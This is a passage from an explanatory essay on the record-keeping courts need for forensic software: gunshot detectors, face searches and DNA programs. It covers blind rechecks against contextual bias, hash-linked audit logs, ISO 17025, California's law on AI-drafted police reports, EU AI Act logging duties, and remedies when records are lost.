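The facts of a case can expose errors in an alert. If the agent in Chicago hadn't been wounded, perhaps nobody would have looked for more shots. The company can't re-examine every alert, so it makes sense to start with those that conflict with a body, a bullet hole or a video.

Some experiments also show that a correct hint helps. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people clips resembling security footage and sometimes told them of an earlier verdict on whether the person in the clip matched a pictured face. Participants who were correctly told that the faces matched were more accurate, faster and more confident. Being better at recognizing faces did not reduce the influence of these statements, although only one participant met the usual standard for a *super-recognizer*,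 someone with exceptional ability.

Stewart and Kukucka call the argument from accuracy "dangerously misguided". They argue that an examiner who reaches the right answer because of a suspect's record has added nothing to that record, but that jurors will count the record and the match as two pieces of evidence.

They are right about trials. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know where a body lies would place the shot within 25 meters of it, a match, 90 percent of the time if the gun was fired there and 1 percent of the time if the noise came from elsewhere. A match is then 90 times as probable if the gun was fired there. An analyst who knows the address and keeps removing sensors might get a match 90 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second. A match would then be only 1.5 times as probable if the gun was fired there, which makes it almost useless as evidence.

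Patrol officers and juries have different needs. Officers looking for a wounded person need the best location available, whether it comes from the sensors or a neighbor. The company should use every fact it has during the emergency and keep the resulting location out of the forensic report.

### A body 200 yards from the alert

Suppose a detective calls the company the next morning to say that a body lies 200 yards from an alert's location. A rule for handling the call could have four steps.

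1. An employee who will not do the calculation takes the call and records who called, when, and what they said.
2. An analyst who has not heard about the body receives the audio, arrival times, air temperature and building heights, and recomputes the location.
3. The analyst records the location, the sensors used, and the reason for rejecting any others.
4. The analyst then learns where the body was. Any revision goes into a second dated report that refers to the first.

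If the analyst places the shot beside the body at step three, prosecutors have strong evidence, and getting it took little more than a second conversation. The detective's call prompted the recheck, but the address did not influence the answer.

The location might instead stay near the original alert. After learning where the body was, the analyst might notice that a warehouse stood between it and two of the sensors, which had probably recorded echoes. That could be a real correction, and the rule allows it, but jurors would learn that the analyst found the explanation only after knowing which answer police expected. They could also consider that the victim may have been shot elsewhere, or that the alert may have been for a different noise.

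The rule is harder to follow if the detective gives the address to the only analyst available. The company should then send the data to someone else, and if it can't, the report should disclose what the analyst knew. Air temperature and building heights don't cause this problem, because they affect how sound travels and don't point to a suspect's address.

Even when the recalculation is blind, the choice of which alerts to recheck is biased, because police will question a location that conflicts with their theory but not a wrong one that fits it. An analyst who is asked for a recheck also knows that somebody doubts the first answer. The company could hide that doubt by mixing disputed alerts with undisputed ones. It should also let defense lawyers request rechecks on the same terms as police, since they have a reason to question the locations that police accept.

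## What record of changes a court needs

The rule for handling a detective's call depends on a record of who called, what the analyst knew and which sensors the analyst rejected. Without that record, a juror can't tell whether a correction was independent or steered by police. Several laws and standards already require parts of it, but none covers all three tools.

### Provenance, logs, custody and validation

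*Provenance* is the documented history of an output, from its origin through every later change. An *audit log* is the system's time-stamped record of who did what to that output. The log is usually the best evidence of provenance because the system writes each entry as the person acts. An analyst's memo written a year later also documents provenance, but it depends on the analyst's memory and candor.

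*Chain of custody* is a record of who held an item between its collection and the trial. It can't show that nobody changed a result. A gunshot-detection company could copy a recording and a report onto a disc, seal the disc, and account for everyone who touched it until trial. The chain would be unbroken even if an analyst had changed the reported location of the gunshot the day before the company made the disc. Validation can't rule out such a change either, because it measures how often a method is right on test samples.

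In the Michael Williams case, a reviewer replaced the label "firecracker". A chain of custody could have shown that the recording was the one the sensors made, and validation could have shown how often reviewers are right when they overrule the software, but neither would have revealed that change.

### The minimum record for each tool

| | Gunshot detector | Face search | DNA software |
|---|---|---|---|
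| Original data | Audio and arrival times from every sensor that picked up the sound, and the air temperature | The unedited photograph or footage | The instrument's data file, before anyone removed a peak |
| Software and settings | Versions of the classifier and the location program, and the permitted timing mismatch | Maker, version, threshold, length of list, and database searched | Version, threshold, number of contributors, hypotheses, reference population and seed |
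| First output | Label with its score, location and shot count | The whole list, with ranks and scores | The first ratio, even if inconclusive |
| Later versions | Every new label, location or count, with the sensors used | Every edited picture and repeated search, and the face forwarded | Every rerun, with its settings |
| For each change | Who made it, when, at whose request, why, and what that person knew about the case | The same | The same |

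Records tend to be least complete for the last row. Cayabyab's report in *Rios* omitted the echoes he had removed, and the state police found no record of a search request in *Miles*. The record needs an entry even when nobody asked for a change. A blank could mean that there was no request or that somebody forgot to record one, but an employee who writes "none" can be asked about it under oath.

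A sensible rule is to log every analysis whose result a person has seen. An analyst who sees four likelihood ratios and reports one has chosen among them, so the log should contain all four. Analysts need room to experiment, and a court has no use for a record of every setting someone typed and deleted before seeing a result.

Ordinary software logs often leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, times and errors is not enough when people and software share a decision. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, when a person checked the result, what they repaired, and who made the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a dispute over an Air Canada chatbot, but a reviewer who overrules a gunshot classifier takes over a decision in the same way.

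### A log for one invented alert

Suppose seven sensors pick up a sound on Elm Street.

| Entry | Time | Who | Output | Request and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 3, 9:14:08 p.m. | Software, version 6.2 | Firework 71%, gunfire 24%. Two bangs, behind 40 Elm Street. Audio from seven sensors saved | Automatic |
| 2 | March 3, 9:14:41 p.m. | Reviewer 52 | Label changed from firework to gunfire. Alert published | No request. Sudden start on all seven recordings, no whistle |
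| 3 | March 4, 9:30 a.m. | Intake clerk 3 | No change | Detective reports a man shot at 52 Elm Street and asks for a recheck of the location. Address withheld from analyst |
| 4 | March 4, 1:05 p.m. | Analyst 9 | Sensor 5 excluded. Location moved 38 meters, to the front of 52 Elm Street | Recheck under entry 3. Sound reached sensor 5 about 310 milliseconds later than the other six predict |
| 5 | March 4, 1:22 p.m. | Analyst 9 | Sensors 2 and 5 excluded. Location 4 meters from entry 4. Not used in report | Test of whether the answer depends on one more sensor |
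| 6 | March 4, 1:40 p.m. | Analyst 9 | Count changed from two bangs to one | Gap between the bangs differs from sensor to sensor, as it would for an echo |
| 7 | March 5, 10:00 a.m. | Analyst 9 | No change. Report issued, with entries 1 to 6 attached | Analyst now told the address |

The new location looks reliable because the analyst apparently didn't know the address, had a physical reason for excluding sensor 5, and got nearly the same answer after dropping another sensor. An outside expert could also check the reason in entry 6, since two shots fired from the same spot reach every sensor with the same time between them.

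A defense lawyer could still ask about the software's first label, firework, which nobody reviewed because the detective had asked only about the location. The wounded man makes gunfire likely, but that evidence comes from the hospital, not the sensors. The lawyer might also question the clerk, since the log contains only the clerk's word that the analyst never heard the address.

### How linked entries expose a later alteration

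Someone with access to this file could later change "firework 71%" to "firework 17%". A *cryptographic hash* makes such a change detectable. It is a calculation that turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a linked log, the system calculates each code from the new entry and the code before it:

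codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

A hash function can give each log entry a code that depends on both the entry and the previous code. In a simplified example, a program represents three log entries by the numbers 41, 18 and 63. To get each code, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The first code is 41, because no code precedes it. The second is 7 × 41 + 18 = 305, which becomes 05. The third is 7 × 5 + 63 = 98. If someone later changes the first entry from 41 to 42, the codes become 42, 12 and 47. Anybody who kept the old final code, 98, will see that the log has changed, even though the third entry is the same.

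The toy function has only a hundred possible codes, so it is easy to find a different entry that gives the same code. SHA-256, a widely used real function, has about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to do this.

Whoever controls the whole log can still defeat the scheme by altering an entry and recalculating every later code, or by deleting the last entry, since the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. Both changes can be detected if someone outside the company has a copy of the latest code, so the system should automatically send it every day to the police department and to a third party, such as a court clerk. Timing also matters, because a digital fingerprint cannot reveal changes made before it was attached. In the Simmons case, the company attached one only when somebody downloaded the audio.

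Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records of this kind for AI agents that write software, but they do not report a system in operation. They point out that a valid signature does not show that the contents are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. If reviewer 52 mistook a firework for a gun, the hashed record will preserve that mistake. It will also preserve a wrong clock time in the first entry and omit any phone call that nobody logged.

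Their delivery system releases a software change only if it has a valid record, and this check would suit forensic work well. A gunshot detection company could likewise program its system to issue a forensic report only if the log is complete. But their format makes naming a human reviewer optional, which would be a mistake in a criminal case.

### What accredited laboratories must keep

The laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to requiring a full history of changes. Its record-keeping clause, *7.5 Technical Records*, requires laboratories to record original observations, data and calculations when they make them. If someone amends a record, the laboratory must keep the original and amended versions and record what changed, when and by whom.

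Unlike the rule on amended reports, this clause also covers work done before a laboratory issues a report. It suggests that discarded runs of a mixture should be in the file, where the defense can ask for them. It does not list who requested a change, or why, among the details to record.

A revised report may still not show what changed. European Accreditation's *Question on Amendments to reports* asks whether a complete replacement report must show how it differs from the one it replaces, and the standard's maintenance group answered no. The new report must refer to the old one, so a lawyer can request both and compare them. But a juror who sees only the new report learns that it replaced an earlier one, not that the ratio fell from 12.6 million to 500,000.

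### California's law on AI-written police reports

California has gone further with a different tool, AI that drafts police reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The resulting law, Section 13663 of the California Penal Code, requires each such report to name the AI program and disclose its use, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail identifying at least who used the AI and what footage went into the report.

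Keeping the first draft is valuable because anyone can compare it with the signed report and see what changed. The audit trail is weaker because it doesn't have to identify everyone who changed a report. The bill's text in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) included that requirement. The Assembly then narrowed the audit trail, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025), and the requirement is not in the law. If a sergeant rewrites a paragraph between the first draft and the officer's signature, the required records need not show that the sergeant did it.

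The law also does not cover gunshot detectors, face searches or DNA software. If an officer dictates that facial recognition identified a man, the agency must keep the AI's draft of that sentence, but it does not have to keep the list of possible matches, even if the man ranked eighth on it.

### The European Union's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for identifying people remotely by their faces. For that software, Article 12 requires the logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These duties were delayed and will now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products.

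That minimum would help a defendant like Tybear Miles, but it does not include scores, the other candidates or edits to the picture. It also requires the input data only for searches that led to a match. In Arteaga's case, the New Jersey search found no match but the New York search did, and the defense would have wanted to see both pictures.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* also requires the police to document each after-the-fact face search in the case file and to show that record on request to the market regulator and the data protection authority. The article doesn't mention defendants, so their access will depend on each country's criminal procedure.

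Gunshot detectors will probably not be covered, because draft examples from the European Commission put real-time gunshot detection outside the law-enforcement category since the systems detect sounds and not people. A separate category covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and a detector that sends out patrol cars automatically might fall into it. The draft also excludes software that matches markings on bullets, because it searches for similarities and does not judge whether evidence is reliable. A maker of DNA software could try the same argument.

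Having a person check the results does not by itself exempt a company whose system is on the high-risk list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not final. Comments closed on June 23, 2026, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported no clear date for a final version.

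The details of the logs are also unsettled. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act uses the word "traceability" once and never defines it. A draft European standard on logging was open for public comment until August 20, 2026. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log can satisfy the letter of the duty without helping anyone decide whether human oversight was possible. For example, a log might show that an officer opened a search result at 2:10 and closed it at 2:11, but not whether the officer looked past the first face.

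### How long to keep it, and who holds it

The EU minimum for keeping logs is six months for the police. The same minimum applies to the company that supplies the system, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Many criminal cases last longer than that. Police asked for the forensic report in the Williams case more than eight months after the shooting, and the *Rios* jury heard the gunshot evidence three years after the murder. The 72-hour limit on data in *Rios* was far shorter than the EU minimum.

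California's approach of tying the record to the report is better. For gunshots, the system could save the longer audio whenever a reviewer publishes an alert, without waiting for a request, and keep it for a year or more. If police make an arrest, the company would keep the file until appeals are over and any sentence has ended. Privacy is a fair reason to delete the rest, because the sensors are in residential neighborhoods and a candidate list consists almost entirely of innocent people. But a sealed file of eight-second clips around loud bangs is much less intrusive than a continuous recording of a street.

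It matters who holds the log, because a police department can't disclose records that it doesn't know its supplier has. According to the digital-rights group EFF, a Colorado department had trouble finding its AI-written reports after a journalist requested them. Axon, which makes the report-writing program Draft One, first replied that there was no filter for them. It then said that it tracked them internally and exported the data.

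The safest arrangement is for the company's system to write the log, while the police automatically receive a copy of each entry and a third party holds the latest hash. If only the company holds the log, prosecutors can say it is beyond their control, and it may disappear when the contract ends. If only the police hold it, the people who request changes also control the evidence of their requests.

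### Cost and the vendors' objections

Keeping the audio from every alert would take little storage. If fifteen sensors each save eight seconds of uncompressed audio, at 48,000 two-byte measurements a second, one alert takes up about 11.5 megabytes. Chicago's roughly 21,000 alerts a year would take up about 240 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Staff time costs more. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) gives the best available figure, though not from policing. It describes a company that added open-source logging to its AI product in about 32 person-hours. The log recorded which customer organization had used the system but not which person. Identifying individuals would have required further changes and raised privacy concerns. A police log without names would be of little use in court, so building one that is usable would probably take more than 32 hours.

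California estimated that the bill would impose minor costs on each of about 600 police agencies, possibly totaling more than $150,000, or about $250 per agency. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police group, objected that the bill would take officers' time and require training and storage without funding. The bill's sponsors, the state's public defenders, answered that Draft One could already do everything the bill required if agencies adjusted its settings.

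EFF found that Draft One did not save the first draft of a report, and quoted an Axon product manager saying this was "by design" to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. After California's law passed, Axon added an option to save it within months, so the obstacle was not technical. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the option as off by default, to give agencies time to update their policies. The program doesn't save edited versions. It records that an officer typed or dictated details before generating the draft, but not the details themselves. An agency can also set drafts to be deleted along with the footage. Axon warns against that setting where reports must be kept longer than the footage, and using it in California could put an agency in breach of the law.

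When software produces a result and a person then changes it, the reader needs a record of the changes to know whether to question the software or the person. Another Axon employee argued that nobody makes an officer with a word processor save every draft, which is reasonable only when one person does all the writing.

The police association also feared that defense lawyers would use the disclosure to discredit reliable reports. Some lawyers will, and an honest correction in a gunshot log may look suspicious to a juror. An analyst who can point to a recorded reason for the change, such as a sound that arrived 310 milliseconds late, can answer much better than one who can't remember why it was made.

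### When the record is missing

If the original data survive, the court should first ask whether someone can repeat the analysis. This is often possible for a gunshot location, even if the first analyst kept no notes. Choosing a remedy becomes hard when both the notes and the data are gone.

The U.S. Constitution gives defendants little protection when evidence is lost. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing from a sexual assault, which ruined the biological evidence on it. The Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the defense does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Some state constitutions give defendants more protection. Routine overwriting by a company is almost never bad faith, so a defendant usually has to rely on the rules of evidence.

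*Exclusion* is the strongest of those remedies. A prosecutor who can't show which sensors an analyst dropped, or why, will struggle to prove that the analyst applied a reliable method reliably, as Rule 702 requires. Bove, while rejecting Anderson's demand for source code, noted that judges may exclude an expert's testimony entirely if the expert stonewalls on cross-examination. (Anderson's lawyers had at least received a log of changes to the code.)

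Judges sometimes apply authentication rules in a similar way. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a New York federal judge who declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A federal court in Mississippi found that movement data from a UPS truck needed more support because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy.

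A judge could exclude only part of the evidence, letting an officer testify that an alert sent a patrol car to Elm Street but keeping out a revised location that nobody can explain. Prosecutors can also refuse such evidence. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept report narratives written with AI, according to EFF. That policy protects defendants, but it also excludes sound reports.

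A judge can instead give an *adverse-inference instruction*, telling jurors that they may assume the missing record would have hurt the side that lost it. This suits a case where the police or their supplier had a duty to keep the record and the remaining evidence is still worth hearing. Its effect is uncertain. The jurors in Youngblood's trial received such an instruction and still convicted him. In 2000, DNA testing of surviving evidence proved him innocent.

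The mildest remedy is to admit the evidence and let the lawyers argue that it deserves *reduced weight*, but jurors are likely to reduce it too little. In the earlier example, a shot location that matched the body was 90 times as probable if the gun was fired there as if it wasn't, provided the analyst didn't know the address. If the analyst did know, the ratio was only 1.5. When the record is missing, a juror who thinks it equally likely that the analyst knew or didn't know should use a ratio of about 3. Even a juror who is 90 percent sure that the analyst didn't know should use a ratio of only 13. Telling the jury only that the notes are missing doesn't convey how much this weakens the evidence.
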